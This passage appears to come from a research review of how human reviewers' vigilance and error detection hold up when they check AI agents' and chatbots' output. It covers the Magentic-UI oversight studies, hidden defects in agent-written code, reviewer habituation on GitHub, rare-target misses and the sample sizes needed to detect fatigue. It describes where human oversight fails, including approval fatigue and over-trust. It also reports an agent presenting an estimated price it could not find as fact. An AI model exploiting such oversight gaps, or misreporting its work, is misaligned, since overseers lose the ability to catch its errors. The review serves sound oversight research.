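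Self-reports can also miss extra load. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 computer science students read short Java programs with and without a chatbot. A small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every 3 to 5 seconds, and students pressed a button each time. Slower responses suggest the main task is using more mental capacity. Responses were 11.2% slower with the chatbot, but NASA-TLX ratings did not change significantly. With 20 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in ratings. When using the chatbot, students also had to read a second window and write questions, so the slowing may reflect switching between tasks more than checking.

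Software developers give mixed accounts of whether AI has made them check more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed developers over time and found that their work shifted moderately towards verification. Yet 69% felt they spent less time overall on six development tasks, and some had become less cautious. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) linked the growing burden of reviewing AI-written code to fatigue and shallow or missed reviews.

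### People overseeing AI agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an AI agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web, runs code and lists its steps for the user. In the first study, people used it to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a youth price that it could not find. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

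For the third study, the team built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Each person judged four finished answers with the new interface and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to judge a wrong answer, when caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
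| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People judged two more answers out of 48 correctly with the new interface. Judging by the reported averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, but wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one. The new interface may also have saved time, but the 95% interval for that effect includes zero.

The increase in confidence is also uncertain, because it is based on 11 missed errors with each interface. One possible reason for the increase is that a green tick appeared beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong.

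Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people on six short programming tasks. A coding agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that visibly failed a test in two. In the other two, the code passed the test but contained a hidden defect. People found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 79% of the cases where they failed to, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

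In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required test, but they often repeated a supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. Only 35 cases produced evidence that could expose the defect, and in five of those, people saw the evidence but did not recognise what it meant. Counting how often reviewers run tests or open files would therefore overstate how well they oversee an agent.

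People fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. This improvement, the opposite of a vigilance decrement, probably occurred because they saw their results between rounds and learned what to look for. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not distinguish fixed defects from missed ones, although physiological arousal fell over the session.

Evidence from actual work covers months instead of hours. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same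 projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues favour an explanation based on habituation, in which reviewers look less closely after many good experiences. But they did not measure code quality, and better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during those months, so their code may have improved. The researchers report that experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but both increase together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. Linking approvals to bugs found later would show whether reviewers had begun to miss more bugs.

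### Six differences from a laboratory watch

These studies do not show how hours of checking affect people's ability to detect errors. How far the laboratory findings apply therefore depends on how closely checking AI output resembles the laboratory tasks.

| Feature | Laboratory watch | Checking AI output at work |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | About 1% of steps on Mackworth's clock, 3.3% of displays in the radar task | Depends on the system and the job, and often unknown |
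| Pace | Usually an event every few seconds | From seconds to many minutes per output |
| Who sets the pace | The experimenter | The reviewer, within a quota or queue, or the agent |
| Memory load | At most a simple standard, such as a normal brightness | Requirements, sources and earlier parts of the output |
| Knowledge needed | A few minutes of practice | Sometimes years of training |
| Stakes | Course credit or a small payment | From almost nothing to serious harm |

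People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they haven't been watching for long. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered displays much as baggage screeners do. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. After later experiments, the same group attributed the effect mainly to a change in people's criterion for reporting a target. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people keep a better criterion afterwards.

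Some of these misses may come from hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect disappeared in a simple search when people could correct their last answer, although later work found that it persisted in harder searches. The effect also occurs in experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed 30% of cancers when the test images were mixed into their normal screening work, where cancer is rare, compared with 12% when half the images in a set showed cancer.

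If readers also miss more errors when errors are rare, most experiments on checking AI output overestimate how many errors people catch at work. Half the answers in the third Magentic-UI study were wrong. Half the sentences in the EEG experiment by Zhu and colleagues were also wrong, and people caught about 88% of the errors. A reviewer would probably catch a smaller share if only one output in fifty contained an error. The size of the drop is uncertain because AI errors can take almost any form, unlike the knives that baggage screeners know how to recognize.

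In the programming experiment, a recent visible failure may have affected how well people caught hidden defects. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people more careful. But people had fixed 39% of hidden defects before any visible failure in a round, so if the effect had only worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. The 9% figure comes from six people, so chance probably explains part of it.

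**Pace and memory load.** In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (2018), Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues suggest that time pressure partly explains why performance tends to decline more steeply on tasks that load memory. For 40 minutes, 57 students watched 1,200 pairs of letters, a new pair every two seconds, and looked for critical ones. Some had to remember which combinations were critical, while others could compare the two letters on the screen. Performance declined more steeply in the memory group than in the comparison group only when the researchers counted responses after a deadline as misses.

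A tired reviewer with enough time may therefore become slower without missing more errors. Memory could still affect accuracy. Someone with the source open beside an AI summary can compare the two directly, but someone checking a long program has to remember what its other parts do. A reviewer who forgot a requirement would miss an error at any time of day, just as Zhu and colleagues' participants probably missed errors because they had forgotten the photograph.

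Reviewers who control the pace can stop, reread or take a break, which should reduce the decline in performance over time. In the programming experiment, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Longer checking probably helped, but fixing a defect also takes time, so checking doesn't account for the whole difference.

A quota or queue can take that control away. People judged the Magentic-UI answers in just under four minutes each, and at that speed 500 answers would take 32 hours. Agents that ask for permission at each step also set the pace. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop attending to what they approve. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, by Conklin, Gao and North (2026),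 proposes showing submarine crews fewer low-priority alerts when they are busy. The paper calls the link between a crew's surroundings and the quality of its reviews an untested hypothesis.

Many AI errors are visible only to people who know the subject, whereas almost anyone can see a clock hand skip. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden programming defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is plausible. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error will miss it even when fresh, so a high miss rate alone is not a sign of fatigue.

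Higher stakes at work may improve detection, at least for a time, as late rewards did in the laboratory. One programmer in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would do more checking on more serious work. Higher stakes can also make people more cautious and so increase false alarms, for example if they could lose their job over a missed error but would face little consequence for a needless query.

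### Which findings should carry over

The finding that should apply best to checking AI output is that people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. It appears in detection tasks, visual search and expert screening, and it does not depend on a particular pace or session length. A reviewer who rarely finds an error has good reason to expect the next output to be correct, so managers should expect reviewers to miss a larger share of errors as an AI system improves. The total number missed can still fall, because the system makes fewer errors.

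Complacency should also affect people who review AI output because, like the people in the flight simulations, they learn which system to trust and often have other duties. A reviewer who has lost track of an agent's steps may be out of the loop in much the same way as a pilot, but can usually stop the work and reread it.

Feelings, performance and brain measures diverged in radar-like monitoring tasks, the daylong experiment by Wiehler and colleagues, and the programming studies. They probably also diverge when people check AI output, so a reviewer's confidence, fatigue rating or theta power cannot replace a count of missed errors.

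Performance is less likely to decline as early when people check a report as it does in laboratory vigilance tasks, because a report stays on the screen, unlike a brief signal, and the reader can pause. The decline may start later or appear as slower work. Fast streams, such as moderating short posts or approving an agent's actions one after another, are more like the laboratory tasks and may show the early decline.

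The shift towards low-effort choices could matter more for reviewers than the decrement, because they repeatedly decide whether to open the source, run another test or accept the output. Nobody has yet shown the shift in choices of this kind, so this is a prediction.

The brain measurements are the weakest basis for predictions about checking AI output, because EEG changes differed between tasks even within the laboratory. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument that "oversight degrades the overseer" partly on brain connectivity results from people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. Those results have weaknesses, and the essay task did not involve oversight.

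### How many errors it takes to see a decline

Suppose a reviewer checks 500 AI outputs a day and 2% of them are wrong, an average of five errors per half-day. If the reviewer catches 85% of errors in the morning and 70% in the afternoon, the miss rate doubles from 15% to 30%.

The reviewer would catch an average of 4.25 errors in the morning and 3.5 in the afternoon. If each half of the day had exactly five errors, the reviewer would still catch at least as many in the afternoon as in the morning on about 42% of days. One day's results are therefore almost useless for judging whether the reviewer is tiring.

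The number of errors needed in each half is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance test, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With rates of 0.85 and 0.70, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.21) / 0.0225 ≈ 118

At five errors per half-day, collecting 118 errors from each half takes about 24 working days, or 12,000 outputs. Testing for a decline as early as Mackworth's means comparing the first half-hour with the second. Each half-hour of an eight-hour day contains about 0.6 errors, so showing the same fall in detection would take about 189 working days.

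The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches or misses each error independently of the others. An AI system often repeats the same kind of mistake, and a reviewer who overlooks it once may overlook it every time, so the real number could be higher. Somebody also has to find the errors the reviewer missed, which means rechecking nearly all of the 12,000 outputs. Over those weeks the reviewer will learn and the company may update the AI system, either of which could change the detection rate.

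Adding five known errors to each half-day would shorten the test to about 12 days, but it would also raise the error rate from 2% to about 4%, which might make the reviewer more alert. Alternatively, 24 reviewers could each do one day. That would show whether detection falls on average, but not which reviewers need a break.

The share of errors that a company's reviewers catch could fall by 15 percentage points every afternoon without the company noticing the drop in its daily figures. The company could also blame fatigue for a bad afternoon that was due to chance.

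### The missing measurements

The table compares five studies of people checking AI output with what a test of sustained verification would need.

| Study | Length | Outputs that were wrong | Brain or body data | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | About an hour | Half | EEG | 27 people, mostly students |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 70 minutes | A fifth | EEG | 34 people |
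| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Eight answers within an hour | Half | None | 12 technology workers |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Six short tasks | Two-thirds | Gaze, heart and breathing | 36 people, seven of them advanced programmers |
| Yu and colleagues | Seven months of separate reviews | Unknown | None | 400 GitHub reviewers |

None of the four experiments combines several hours of checking with an error rate near 2%. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues (2026) for the claim that repeated verification can add to load and fatigue, but that claim alone does not establish how detection changes from hour to hour. To measure this, researchers would need to plant known errors at random times and keep their difficulty constant throughout. They should also plant a few obvious errors to detect lapses in attention.

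Researchers would also need to record brain activity and error detection together throughout the session. At a 2% error rate, each person would miss too few errors to calculate an average brain response to missed errors, so recordings taken just before each error would be more useful. Researchers could use the correct outputs to count false warnings.

The EEG experiments on verification did not include expert reviewers. Researchers could have lawyers, doctors or senior programmers review their usual kind of material, and compare AI output with human work containing the same errors. Without that comparison, a decline over the day would show that reviewing is tiring, but not that reviewing AI output is more tiring.

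Workplaces could supply some of this evidence from their own records. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) suggests tracking review time per AI output, the number of repeated prompts and how often people discard suggestions, but notes that few development tools record these measures yet. The records would also need to include the errors people missed, because a shorter review can mean either skill or carelessness.

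The other gap is that none of these studies tested whether detection improved after a break, or whether reviewers were back to their usual level the next morning. Researchers could test this by giving some reviewers a 15-minute break after two hours while others continue, then retesting everyone that afternoon and after a night's sleep. They would need to count missed errors each time as well as ask about fatigue.
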